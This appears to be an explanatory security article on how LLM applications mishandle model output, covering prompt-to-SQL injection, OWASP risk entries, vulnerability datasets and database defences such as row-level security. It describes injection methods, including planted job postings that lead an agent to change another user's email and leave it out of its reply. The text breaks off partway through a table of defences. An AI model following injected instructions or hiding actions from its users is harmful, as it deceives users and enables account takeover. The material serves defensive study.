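# Unsafe handling of model output in LLM applications: SQL injection, deserialization, path traversal and dynamic evaluation

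## How model output becomes a command

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and returns text. It cannot query a database, open a file or run a program by itself, so developers connect it to software that acts on its output. A database engine runs a query the model wrote. A loader rebuilds program objects from data in the model's reply, a step called deserialization. A file system opens a path the model named, and a function such as Python's eval computes an expression the model supplied.

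Anyone who can steer the model's text can therefore steer the query, object, path or expression. These flaws are old. SQL injection lets an attacker alter a query written in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with most databases. Path traversal lets an attacker use a crafted file name to reach a file outside the permitted directory. Unsafe deserialization and unsafe evaluation can both lead to remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. LLMs have added a new route for an outsider's words to reach the database, file system, deserializer or evaluator, through a model whose replies nobody can fully predict.

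### One question, from the chat box to the database and back

Many developers use an LLM application framework, a library such as LangChain, LlamaIndex or Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, to connect a language model to data, tools and code. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) follows one question through an early version of LangChain. The test application is a small job board with a chatbot, and a user called Alice asks the chatbot for the five best-paid jobs in London.

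LangChain's code inserts Alice's question into a prompt template, a prepared text with gaps to fill in, before sending it to the model. The template describes the model as an expert in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, and includes rules to request only the columns needed and return no more than a set number of rows. It then gives a form with four fields (question, SQL query, SQL result, answer) and a description of the database's tables. Alice's question goes at the end, in the first field of the form.

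The model continues the text by filling in the next field with an SQL query. LangChain stops it there, because otherwise it would also fill in the result field with made-up rows. LangChain then extracts the query from the reply, runs it on the database and appends the returned rows to the same prompt, which also contains the template's instructions. In a second call, the model has only the answer field left to fill in, and Alice reads that the list starts with a product manager's post at 120,000 and ends with a frontend developer's at 80,000.

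Model providers now offer a tidier arrangement, the tool call: a structured request by the model that the application run a named function with given arguments. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, the exchange has five steps:

1. The application sends the model a prompt, together with descriptions of the functions it may request.
2. The model replies with a function's name and arguments.
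3. The application's own code runs the function.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with everything that went before.
5. The model writes its final answer, or requests another call.

When asked about the weather in Paris, the model returns a request to call the weather function with "Paris" as the location. The function returns 25 degrees, and the model puts that into a sentence in its second reply.

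The model never runs anything. LangChain's documentation states that the model "only generates a request", and a separate executor handles it. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* describes the same division of labor. Any damage therefore happens in the application's ordinary program code, which is also where a developer can prevent it.

OpenAI recommends a strict setting that makes the model's arguments match a declared schema. The schema fixes each argument's type and, where the developer lists them, its permitted values, but it does not restrict the contents of a free-text argument. A file name that points outside its intended folder is still a string, so the setting allows it.

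An agent repeats this exchange until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds. *Agents*, a page of LangChain's documentation, gives an example in which a user asks which wireless headphones are most popular and whether the shop has them in stock. The model first requests a product search, reads in the results that one pair of headphones ranks top, and then requests a stock check with that product's name as the argument. The name went straight from the search results into the next function, though neither the user nor the developer had typed it. The risk is small in a stock check, but LangChain also provides ready-made tools for querying SQL databases, working with file systems and running Python code, and text from a search result can reach those tools in the same way.

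### Instructions and data in one string

Injection attacks are older than language models. Suppose a shop's website asks for a surname and looks up the customer. The program builds its query by joining a fixed beginning, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. If a customer enters O'Brien, the query fails, because an apostrophe ends a text value in SQL. The database engine ends the name at O, tries to parse the rest as part of the command, and reports an error. If an attacker instead follows the apostrophe with text that the engine can parse, the engine runs it. *Command injection*, a set of lecture notes from Rutgers University, covers the same pattern in commands to the operating system's shell.

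Database engines, shells, template engines and Python's eval are all interpreters, components that execute text as instructions. The problem arises when a program passes an interpreter a single string that mixes the developer's instructions with a stranger's data, because nothing in the string marks who wrote which part. Parameterized queries solve this for databases by keeping the query text fixed and sending the values separately. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* points out that the engine then never treats what a user types as an instruction.

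Security engineers call a point where untrusted data enters a program, such as a form field, a *source*. A *sink* is a sensitive operation that the data may reach, such as a query, a file open or a call to eval. Data is *tainted* if untrusted input has influenced it, and analysts track this taint from source to sink. A *trust boundary* is the line that data crosses when it passes from people or programs outside the developer's control into code that acts with the application's own authority. In the surname example, the form field is the source, the database call is the sink, and the tainted surname crosses the trust boundary without a check.

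In an LLM application, the model sits between source and sink. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) examined eight kinds of classic web flaw in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* and concluded that the vulnerability usually already exists in a component that accepts input with too few checks, such as a database engine, template renderer, parser or browser. The model carries the attacker's influence to that component.

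A model makes tainted data harder to track. In an ordinary program, tainted values are copied and joined, so an analyst can follow the characters, but a model rewrites its input. When Pedro and colleagues asked their chatbot in plain English, with no SQL in the request, to change another person's phone number, the model produced a valid SQL statement that did so. Nobody can reliably tell which words of a prompt shaped which words of a reply, so the cautious rule is to treat the whole reply as tainted if any part of the prompt was.

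### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its task. In direct prompt injection, the text comes from the user. For example, a translation service might use a template that asks the model to translate the user's text into French. If a user types a request to ignore the translation and write a limerick, and the model writes one, the user has injected a prompt.

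In indirect prompt injection, the instructions reach the model inside content it reads. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system because the recruiter gives the CV to the model. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list web pages, emails, code repositories and the results of tool calls among the places where such instructions can be hidden. They also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies.

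David C argues that the resemblance to SQL injection misleads people. A database engine treats instructions and data differently, so a developer can keep them apart. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the template's instructions and the candidate's CV. Researchers have trained models to prioritize the developer's instructions and have labelled outside content, and he accepts that these measures make attacks harder. But the underlying technology doesn't distinguish instructions from data, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

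If he is right, developers have to plan for outsiders sometimes steering the model. The harm depends on what the application does with the reply. In the translation service, the user gets a limerick instead of a translation. Natanzi and Tang likewise observe that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with write access to a database.

### The confused deputy

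In Pedro and colleagues' job board, visitors have a chat box but no direct access to the database. The application connects to the database with permission to run every type of SQL statement on every table. On a conventional website, such broad permissions are tolerable because the developer writes each query in advance and visitors can only choose among them. When a model writes the queries, visitors can influence what it writes, and the database runs the result with the application's permissions. Pedro and colleagues found that with LangChain's default template, the chatbot would produce any query the user requested, which amounted to full read and write access for anyone who could open the page.

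This is called the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to act for them using privileges they don't have. In the standard definition, from GCVE's *CWE 441*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, an intermediary forwards a request without sufficiently preserving its origin, so the request appears to be the intermediary's own. The job board's database engine followed its own rules, because it received a well-formed query from an account with the right to send it.

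Natanzi and Tang call the confused deputy the most dangerous pattern in agents. They propose keeping the origin attached so that the system knows who authorized each action and which untrusted content influenced it. David C is less hopeful. He argues that developers can fix the classical version, but that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so it is prudent to assume that connecting a tool to a model gives the attacker control of the tool. Designers would then ask what the worst outcome of that control would be.

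OpenAI's guide recommends a smaller precaution to improve accuracy. If the application already knows an order number from an earlier menu, the code should pass it to the refund function instead of having the model fill it in. This also helps with security, because injected text cannot change a value that never goes through the model. The text might still trigger a refund, but only for that order.

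### When the user is honest

An application cannot relax its handling of model output even when it trusts its users, such as a company's own staff. In Alice's case, the prompt for the second model call contains database rows that other people wrote.

Pedro and colleagues tested whether an attacker could manipulate a database chatbot through a stored record. The attacker used an ordinary web form to save a record telling the model to disregard the instructions and answer that there were no job postings. The record had no effect until another user asked about jobs and the chatbot reported that there were none. Over 30 runs, the attack worked every time on the simple version of the chatbot, which sends one query per question, and in 60% of runs on the agent version, which can send several. The agent was also open to a more serious attack, in which a planted record suggested a further query and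 the agent ran it in response to another user's question. This worked in every run.

Those figures come from a 2023 GPT-3.5 model in an application the researchers built for the purpose, so they shouldn't be read as rates for current systems. Newer tests suggest that an attack's success depends a good deal on the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models with five attack scenarios, each meant to make a server send web requests of the attacker's choosing, and the models differed substantially in how often they complied. A better model makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't remove the path from planted text to sink.

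Model output can do harm without an attacker. A query that deletes too many rows does the same damage if the model simply misread the request. Much of LangChain's 2023 template consists of warnings against ordinary mistakes, such as querying columns that do not exist. Pedro and colleagues saw slight variation between runs even at the setting meant to make replies repeatable. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) name unpredictable replies as one of two conditions for the attacks they studied. The other is that frameworks execute the model's code without adequate checks.

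The receiving code has to treat a model's reply as it would treat a form field from an unknown visitor. The security organization OWASP calls failure to do this improper output handling. Natanzi and Tang state the working rule for databases: the model may propose a query, but the query should run only if it passes a validator and a policy check.

### How the flaws get their numbers

Records of these flaws often use three abbreviations. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one vulnerability in one product. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) number identifies a type of weakness, from a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, grades severity from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks; 13 received CVE numbers, and six of those scored 9.8 on CVSS. The CWE catalogue has an entry for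 unchecked model output, but MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages using it for real vulnerabilities, and GCVE's *CWE-1426* listed only three vulnerabilities in July 2026. The older CWE numbers, which identify the sink's own weakness, are still the useful ones.

| Sink | What it interprets | CWE number |
|---|---|---|
| Query engine | Text, as commands to read, change or delete records | CWE-89, SQL injection |
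| Deserializer | Stored or transmitted data, as directions for rebuilding program objects | CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data |
| File system | A path, including the parts that mean "go up one directory" | CWE-22, path traversal |
| Evaluator | Text, as program code, an expression or a template | CWE-94, code injection; CWE-95 for eval and similar calls |

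## What "improper output handling" means

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has published a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on large language models since 2023. The fifth entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, defines the term as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of a model's output before it goes to other components. Validating output means checking that it is acceptable, and sanitizing it means removing or neutralizing the dangerous parts. Because a prompt can control what the model writes, OWASP compares the flaw to giving users indirect access to additional functionality.

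OWASP gives five common examples. An application may pass the model's reply to a system shell or to a function such as exec or eval, which leads to remote code execution. A browser may interpret JavaScript or Markdown that the model wrote. This allows cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs in someone else's browser. The other three are an SQL query run without proper parameterization, a file path built from unsanitized output, and an email template filled with unescaped output, which can aid phishing. Deserialization is not among the five, but a loader that rebuilds objects from a model's reply also fits the definition.

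Six conditions can make the damage worse. The application may give the model more privileges than its users are meant to have, or it may be vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Third-party extensions may not validate their inputs. The developers may have failed to encode output for its destination (HTML, JavaScript or SQL), to log and monitor what the model produces, or to limit the rate of use and watch for anomalies.

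OWASP makes seven recommendations:

1. Treat the model as any other user, trust nothing by default, and validate what it sends to backend functions.
2. Follow OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, a long list of specific controls, for validation and sanitization.
3. Encode output before showing it to users, so that a browser displays any code in it instead of running it.
4. Match the encoding to the destination, such as HTML encoding for a web page or SQL escaping for a database query.
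5. Use parameterized queries or prepared statements for every database operation that involves model output.
6. Set a strict Content Security Policy, a set of rules about which scripts a browser may run on a page.
7. Log and monitor output for unusual patterns that might indicate an attack.

The seven recommendations are mostly the usual advice for web applications, applied to the model instead of the visitor. None of them is to give the application fewer permissions, although excess privilege is the first aggravating condition listed. That advice appears in a neighboring entry, Excessive Agency.

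### One deleted database, four kinds of failure

One scenario in the 2025 entry describes a chat feature that lets users craft SQL queries. A user asks for a query that deletes all the database's tables, and if nobody checks the model's query before it runs, the database deletes them.

In this scenario, the user openly asked for a deletion and the model wrote a well-formed statement to carry it out. No one hid part of a command inside a value, as the attacker did in the surname example. The statement has no values to send separately, so parameterizing it would change nothing. The application needed to check what the statement does, or use a database account that cannot delete tables. The entry therefore covers two flaws, one where a value turns into a command and one where the application runs a complete command it should have refused.

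Whether the request also counts as prompt injection depends on what the developer intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's definition covers input that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend. If the developer built the feature to write any query a user wants, the request is not prompt injection. If the template told the model to write only queries that read data, the request is a direct prompt injection. If an attacker planted the request in a product review that the model read while answering someone else's question, it would be an indirect injection. In each case the application runs the deletion it receives, so the missing check is the same.

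Excessive agency concerns the power the application gives the model. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, and lists its main causes as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The chat feature's account had permission to delete tables, which a lookup feature doesn't need, and the query ran without anyone's approval. Removing that permission would have prevented the deletion. But the model could still write a query that reads another customer's records, so the application would need to check its output.

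Overreliance is the broader problem of depending too much on a model's accuracy. Suppose a manager asks the same chat feature how many deliveries were late, the model counts the wrong column, and the manager drops a supplier because of the answer. A security check would have allowed the query, because it was harmless and the account had permission to run it. To avoid the mistake, the manager needed some reason to doubt the number.

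Wrong answers are harder to distinguish from unsafe ones when software acts on them. OWASP has renamed Overreliance to Misinformation. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents, that entry now covers wrong output, while Improper Output Handling covers unsafe use of output. Both apply when a model misreads a request to clear some search filters and writes a query that deletes data, and an application runs it. Excessive Agency would also apply if the account could delete tables.

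### From second place to tenth

OWASP's definition has changed less than the risk's name or rank. In version 0.5 of the list, OWASP (2023) called the risk Insecure Output Handling, numbered it LLM02, and described plugins or apps that accept a model's output without scrutiny. The 2025 entry repeats the definition from the full 2023 entry, OWASP's *LLM02*, almost word for word, including the contrast with overreliance. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates version 0.5 to May 2023, version 1.1 to October 2023 and the 2025 edition to November 2024.

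The 2023 list also had a separate entry, insecure plugin design, for tools that models call. According to Respan, its contents moved to two entries in the 2025 list, Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. The 2025 output-handling entry still mentions tools, since one of its six conditions is unvalidated input to third-party extensions.

In the August 2026 edition of its list, OWASP (2026) moved Improper Output Handling to LLM10, the last entry. It fell further than any other entry, but its scope grew. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it now explicitly includes terminals and code editors that act on ANSI escape sequences, the control codes that change what a terminal displays. It also includes programs that automatically fetch external resources mentioned in a reply, because an attacker can use the fetch to send data out. Respan adds insecure code that AI assistants generate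 at scale.

The number LLM05 now refers to Data and Model Poisoning, so it is ambiguous without a year. In August 2026, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026).

The fall to tenth place is weak evidence that the flaw has become rarer or less serious, because the ranking is relative. Invicti attributes the drop to the entries above it becoming more urgent. Practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking, and a collection of incidents counts for the rest. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), OWASP arranges the ten entries in three rings. Attacks enter at the outer ring, for example through prompt injection, and do their final harm at the center, as stolen data or runaway costs. Improper output handling is in the middle ring, among the weaknesses that carry an attack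 inward.

### Agents and unexpected code execution

The 2026 edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 covers only models that act as components inside an application. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that once a model becomes an actor with tools, memory and downstream consequences, its risks belong to a separate list, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. That list appeared on December 9, 2025, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

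Its fifth entry, ASI05, is Unexpected Code Execution. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes it as agents generating or executing unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05* explains that the entry extends prompt injection and improper output handling to chains of tools and to code that runs directly in memory. In one pattern, a generated serialized object triggers code execution in the program that loads it. The 2025 entry's five examples do not include this deserialization case. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* also lists agent deserialization, along with unsafe code generation and shell execution.

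The agentic entry puts more emphasis on isolation and review. A validator for a translation service can reasonably reject any reply that contains a shell command, but a coding agent has to produce commands to be useful, and a harmful command may look much like a helpful one. Isolation limits what the command can reach, and review means that a person or another check examines it before it runs.

Many applications fall under both lists. Both versions of the job-board chatbot pass model-written SQL to a database, but the simple version fits the description of a component and the agent version is closer to an actor. Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both lists because many real incidents fall on the boundary between them.

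### Whether the attack needs the model

By incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten in the 2026 ranking. Help Net Security reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the public databases. The count may also be low because MITRE steers analysts toward older, better-known weaknesses, so an attack that started with a planted prompt may be recorded as ordinary code injection. According to Invicti, the data behind the ranking cover 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. DCOD reports that the classification was automated.

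In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) took on a related task, deciding whether a model triggers a given vulnerability. They concluded that nobody could reliably automate this because the records aren't precise enough, and they sorted the cases by hand into two classes. An LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is one that attackers can exploit only through an action of the model. An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability is a flaw in LLM software that the model's actions do not trigger.

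The model can act in three ways under this definition. It can generate something that an interpreter runs, such as code or a query. It can decide something, such as which tool to call and with what arguments. It can also produce output that other software renders, parses or evaluates unsafely.

Ma and colleagues started with the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people to report flaws in AI software. They searched three public vulnerability databases for those components and removed duplicates, which left 2,888 records. Five security researchers, each with more than three years' experience, traced how an attacker's input reached the vulnerable operation. They labeled the cases independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

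Of the 2,888 records, 2,772 were unrelated to LLMs. The remaining 116 form the LiLCVE dataset, which contains 75 LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. The model was therefore necessary in about a third of the relevant cases and 1.4% of all records. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier dataset of LLM-related flaws, where the attack needed a model in only 11 of 1,229 cases.

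These figures show that a flaw in AI software usually has little to do with the model's behavior. They are weaker evidence of how often model output causes harm. The researchers excluded cases with insufficient evidence from the LLM-in-the-loop group, so 41 is a cautious count. The databases also mostly record flaws in software that other people install, so a badly checked query in a company's private chatbot would rarely appear there.

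The 41 cases fall into five categories. In 20, the application executed code or an expression that the model had generated. Seven involved generated queries in SQL or languages such as Cypher, which some graph databases use. Another seven involved an agent's choice of tool or tool arguments. In four, the application unsafely rendered HTML, Markdown or other interface content from the model, and in three the flaw was in code that parsed or dispatched the model's reply. The seven agent cases overlap with what OWASP calls excessive agency, so not every LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is a case of improper output handling.

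Injection and execution weaknesses account for 65.9% of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop cases. The LLM-ecosystem group looks more like ordinary software, with path traversal, web request flaws and resource exhaustion prominent. Databases rated 51.2% of the LLM-in-the-loop cases critical, the top severity band. Ma and colleagues are inconsistent about how far this share exceeds those of LLM-ecosystem and conventional vulnerabilities, giving gaps of 15.5% and 30.3% in the abstract but 28.8% and 35.1% in the body. The 51.2% share is safer to use, though it represents only 21 vulnerabilities. Some of the excess probably reflects the kind of sink, since nearly half of the 41 cases involve code execution, which tends to score high whether or not a model is involved.

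### Hard cases

The test is easy to apply to a chatbot that runs a model-written query, but harder to apply when a vulnerability involves an LLM application's file or store that may never have held model output. The table applies the definitions to four cases.

| Case | How the attack works | Must the model act? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A query the model writes | A user's request or planted text shapes the query, and the application runs it | Yes | LLM-in-the-loop |
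| A path in a prompt configuration file | An attacker supplies the file, and the framework opens the path while loading the prompt | No | LLM-ecosystem |
| A stored checkpoint (the saved state of an agent) | An attacker alters the store directly, or gets the model to return crafted data that the application saves and later rebuilds as an object | Only by the second route | Depends on the route |
| A model file loaded from disk | A crafted file triggers code while the program loads it | No | LLM-ecosystem |

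The model file is a misleading case because a model is involved, but the program only loads the file as data, and the attack succeeds before the model has processed any prompt. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2024-11394 in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for language models, where a crafted model file could lead to code execution through unsafe deserialization. The path in a configuration file resembles another of their examples, CVE-2024-7034, which attackers could exploit through ordinary requests to Open WebUI, an interface for language models.

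The definition of an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is ambiguous when applied to stored checkpoints. Ma and colleagues describe it in one place as a flaw whose exploitation must involve a model, and in another as a flaw triggered by a model's action. An attacker might be able to put crafted data in a checkpoint store either by writing to it directly or by steering the model, with the same loader rebuilding the data in both cases. This flaw would not be LLM-in-the-loop under the first description, because the attacker can bypass the model, but it could be under the second. The answer may also differ between installations, since one company might expose its checkpoint store to other programs and another might allow only the agent to write to it.

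The same difficulty arises with tools. One of the paper's LLM-in-the-loop examples is CVE-2025-5273, a vulnerability in an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools to models through the Model Context Protocol. Ma and colleagues classify it this way because the exploit depends on the model choosing a tool and constructing its arguments. If an installation also let outsiders call the tool directly, they could exploit it without the model.

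The class affects which defenses work. A model that resists injected instructions may lower the odds of an attack that has to pass through it, but it does not protect against a malicious model file or a direct request to a flawed web interface.

### Eight old flaws with a model in the path

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sort attacks by the kind of component that receives the model's output. They call the scheme LLM2X, where X stands for a classic web vulnerability. It has eight variants, five based on documented attacks and three that they constructed by analogy.

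| Variant | What happens after the model or its memory has come under the attacker's influence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LLM2SQLi | A database runs a harmful query (SQL injection) | Documented |
| LLM2XSS | A browser runs a script in the reply (cross-site scripting) | Documented |
| LLM2SSTI | A template engine on the server evaluates the reply (server-side template injection) | Documented |
| LLM2CommandInjection | A tool passes the model's argument to the operating system as part of a command | Documented |
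| LLM2IDOR | A backend returns a record without checking that the user may see it (insecure direct object reference) | Documented |
| LLM2CSRF | A forged request from the victim's logged-in browser has already altered the agent's stored memory, which the model later reads (cross-site request forgery) | Constructed |
| LLM2XXE | An unsafe parser processes XML that the model wrote (XML external entity attack) | Constructed |
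| LLM2SSRF | The server sends a web request of the attacker's choosing (server-side request forgery) | Constructed |

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian locate the flaw in the component that receives the model's output, while Ma and colleagues describe LLM-in-the-loop threats as "caused by LLMs". The two accounts conflict less than the wording suggests. A template engine that evaluates any text it receives is unsafe no matter what wrote the text, which supports the view that the flaw existed before the model was added. If the engine receives text only from the model, an outsider can exploit the flaw only through the model, so the flaw also meets the LLM-in-the-loop test.

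Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian limit their study to traditional web vulnerabilities, so their scheme leaves out attacks in which the model's output runs as program code, the largest category in LiLCVE with 20 of its 41 cases. But their scheme includes attacks on an agent's memory, which are hard to classify with the LLM-in-the-loop test. In LLM2CSRF, the forged request changes the stored memory without any help from the model. The model becomes involved only when it retrieves the altered memory, perhaps in a later conversation, and the memory influences a recommendation or the use of a tool. The attack therefore needed the model only if the harm was what the agent did after reading the altered memory, rather than the alteration itself.

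## SQL injection when the model writes the query

A model can supply a value for a database query that the developer wrote, such as the city to search in. It can choose part of the query's structure, such as the column to sort by. Or it can write the whole statement, as the job-board chatbot's model does. Programmers have long had reliable protection against injection in the first two cases. In the third, they have to limit what the database will do with the statement.

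### Values, names and whole statements

Suppose the job board gives the model a tool that takes a city and returns the jobs there. The developer writes one parameterized query with a placeholder for the city, and the model's tool call supplies a value such as "London". The database engine parses the query before it uses the value, so it only compares the value with the city column, whatever the model supplies. If the value contains SQL, the engine looks for a city with that name and returns no jobs.

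Framework developers still make mistakes with this kind of query. According to LlamaIndex's *ChangeLog* (2025), the developers switched a retriever for the DuckDB database to a prepared statement in December 2024. The database engine parses a prepared statement before filling in the values. In June 2025, the Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database published *GHSA-v3c8-3pr6-gr7p* (2025), a critical SQL injection advisory for the same framework. An attacker could read and write data, possibly including other users' data, depending on how a web application used the library.

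Parameterization does not check whether the user is allowed to see the records a value selects. If a tool takes a customer number and the model supplies another customer's, the query returns that customer's records. The application should take the customer number from the user's login, just as the application supplies the order number itself in OpenAI's refund example.

Placeholders also don't work for table and column names, because the engine needs those names to plan the query before it receives the values. If the model chooses the sort column, the developer has to put the column's name into the query text. To do this safely, the code compares the model's choice with an allowlist, such as salary, title and posting date, and either inserts its own copy of the matching name or rejects the request.

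A model might return a filter as structured data with a field name, a comparison and a value. The code should check the field name and the comparison against lists of allowed values and send the value as a parameter. Developers can easily protect the value but forget the field name, because it looks like part of the program even when the model wrote it. LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents, had an injection vulnerability of this kind in its filter keys, which the section on stored agent state covers.

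Parameterization protects a fixed SQL statement from untrusted values, so it doesn't help when the model writes the whole statement. An allowlist can restrict the query to approved tables and columns, but the query can still return every row in them. The same is true of Cypher, a graph database language. CVE-2024-8309 is a prompt injection flaw in the LangChain component that has a model write Cypher queries.

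Many chatbots don't need to let the model write its own SQL. Alice's question about the five best-paid jobs in London needs only a city, a sort column and a number of rows, and a developer could build a tool that accepts those. The tool would fail on questions the developer did not anticipate, such as which employers have raised their salaries since spring. Developers let models write SQL to answer questions like that.

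### Twelve orders out of ten thousand

A shop stores its orders in a table of 10,000 rows. Customer 42 has placed 12 of them. She logs in and asks the shop's chatbot to list her orders, and the model should write this query:

```sql
SELECT id, total FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 42;
```

Instead, it leaves out the condition:

```sql
SELECT id, total FROM orders;
```

The omission might be an ordinary mistake, or someone might have caused it with injected text, but the database engine handles the query the same way in either case.

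Suppose the chatbot uses one database account for all customers, with permission to read the whole table. The database returns 10,000 rows, 9,988 of which belong to other people. The application then adds the rows to the prompt for the model's second call. Even if the reply mentions only a few rows, the other customers' data has already left the database, and it may end up in the application's logs or with the company that hosts the model.

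Returning fewer rows would make the leak smaller but would not make the answer right. If the query returned five arbitrary rows, there would be about a 0.6% chance that any of them was hers. A question about her total spending would be worse in one respect. The model would write a query that returned a single number, the shop's entire turnover, and people might not notice the leak.

PostgreSQL and some other databases offer row-level security, which attaches a rule, called a policy, to the table itself. The developer writes it once:

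```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

Before each request, the application stores the logged-in customer's number in the setting app.customer_id. The engine then applies the rule to every query that reads the table, as if the query contained the condition. The model's faulty query now returns the customer's 12 orders, and a query for the sum returns their total. If injected text leads the model to write a query for customer 43's orders, it returns no rows, because no row can belong to both customers.

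PostgreSQL ignores policies for superusers, the accounts with unlimited rights, and by default for the table's owner. The sample code in Pedro and colleagues' study connects to the database as "postgres", the usual name of the superuser, so a policy would have no effect there. An SQL command can change a setting like app.customer_id, so if the application runs any statement the model writes, the model could change the number to 43 and then read that customer's orders. The application therefore has to reject statements that change settings. It also has to set the number again for each request, because a reused connection may otherwise give one customer the previous customer's rights.

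### Prompt-to-SQL injection

Pedro and colleagues named this kind of attack prompt-to-SQL injection. They released their study as a preprint in 2023 and published it at the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering under a new title, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*. They tested seven attacks on their job board, which ran LangChain 0.0.189 and PostgreSQL 14, and repeated each attack 30 times with GPT-3.5.

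Three of the attacks (deleting a table, changing another user's phone number and listing the users table) used LangChain's default template, which doesn't forbid any of them. All three worked every time.

The researchers then added rules to the prompt, including one that told the model to write only queries that read data and to answer any request for a change with the word REFUSE. A simple request to ignore the instructions and delete a table failed. A longer message succeeded in every run, on both the simple chatbot and the agent. It claimed special permission, included an invented record of the same request being carried out, and ended by repeating the request. The invented record looked like LangChain's form already filled in, so the model copied the pattern.

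Another rule gave the model the user's ID and told it to return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the ID to be both 1 and 2, so the result was empty. But when the user claimed to be user 2, the model left out the condition for user 1, and the query returned the address. This attack also succeeded every time. Row-level security produces the same contradiction, but the database engine adds the condition for user 1 after the model has written the query, so nothing in the conversation can remove it.

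Pedro and colleagues accept that more elaborate prompts, such as ones with examples of malicious requests, might resist attacks better. They know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input.

The remaining two attacks were indirect. One planted record made the chatbot report no jobs, and the other made the agent run a further query. For the second, the attacker saved a job posting that imitated the agent's working notes, so that the model would continue as if it had already answered. The posting also contained instructions to replace a named user's email address with the attacker's, answer the original question again and leave the posting out of the reply. When another user asked for the job descriptions, the agent read the posting, ran the update, queried the postings again and returned an ordinary list, so the user saw nothing unusual. The attacker could then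 use the new email address to take over the named user's account.

The researchers repeated the tests with GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and four openly available models: Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu made too many errors to run the agent. Every attack except the email one worked fully on all five remaining models, counting GPT-3.5. The researchers could not reproduce the email attack on GPT-4. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address, but then either revealed the attack in the reply or kept repeating the update without answering.

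Pedro and colleagues attribute the PaLM 2 and Llama 2 failures to difficulty following complicated instructions, rather than to the models detecting the attack. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and required complex prompts. These confused most of the other models, so the researchers had to simplify the attacks for them. A weak model may therefore look resistant in a test because it cannot follow the attacker's instructions, and it may become easier to exploit as it gets better at following instructions.

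These models are now several generations old, and newer SQL results are scarce. In 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian still used the study by Pedro and colleagues as their main example of SQL injection through a model. Current models may well refuse the simplest requests. But Pedro and colleagues deliberately gave the chatbot unrestricted access to the database so that the model's refusal would be the only safeguard, and their results show what happens when the model doesn't refuse.

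### Four defences and their cost

To test defences, Pedro and colleagues added a LangChain chatbot to an existing online bookshop application and filled the shop's database with 212,404 books and about two million reviews from a public Amazon dataset. Without protection, all the attacks worked there too, with the planted text placed in product reviews.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks it stopped | Measured cost |
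|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted database role | The chatbot connects through an account that can only read | Table deletion, record changes, the bypass of the read-only prompt rule, the planted email change | Negligible |
| Query rewriting | A parser replaces each sensitive table in the model's query with a subquery that returns only the user's rows | Listing the users table, reading another user's data | 1.87 milliseconds on average |
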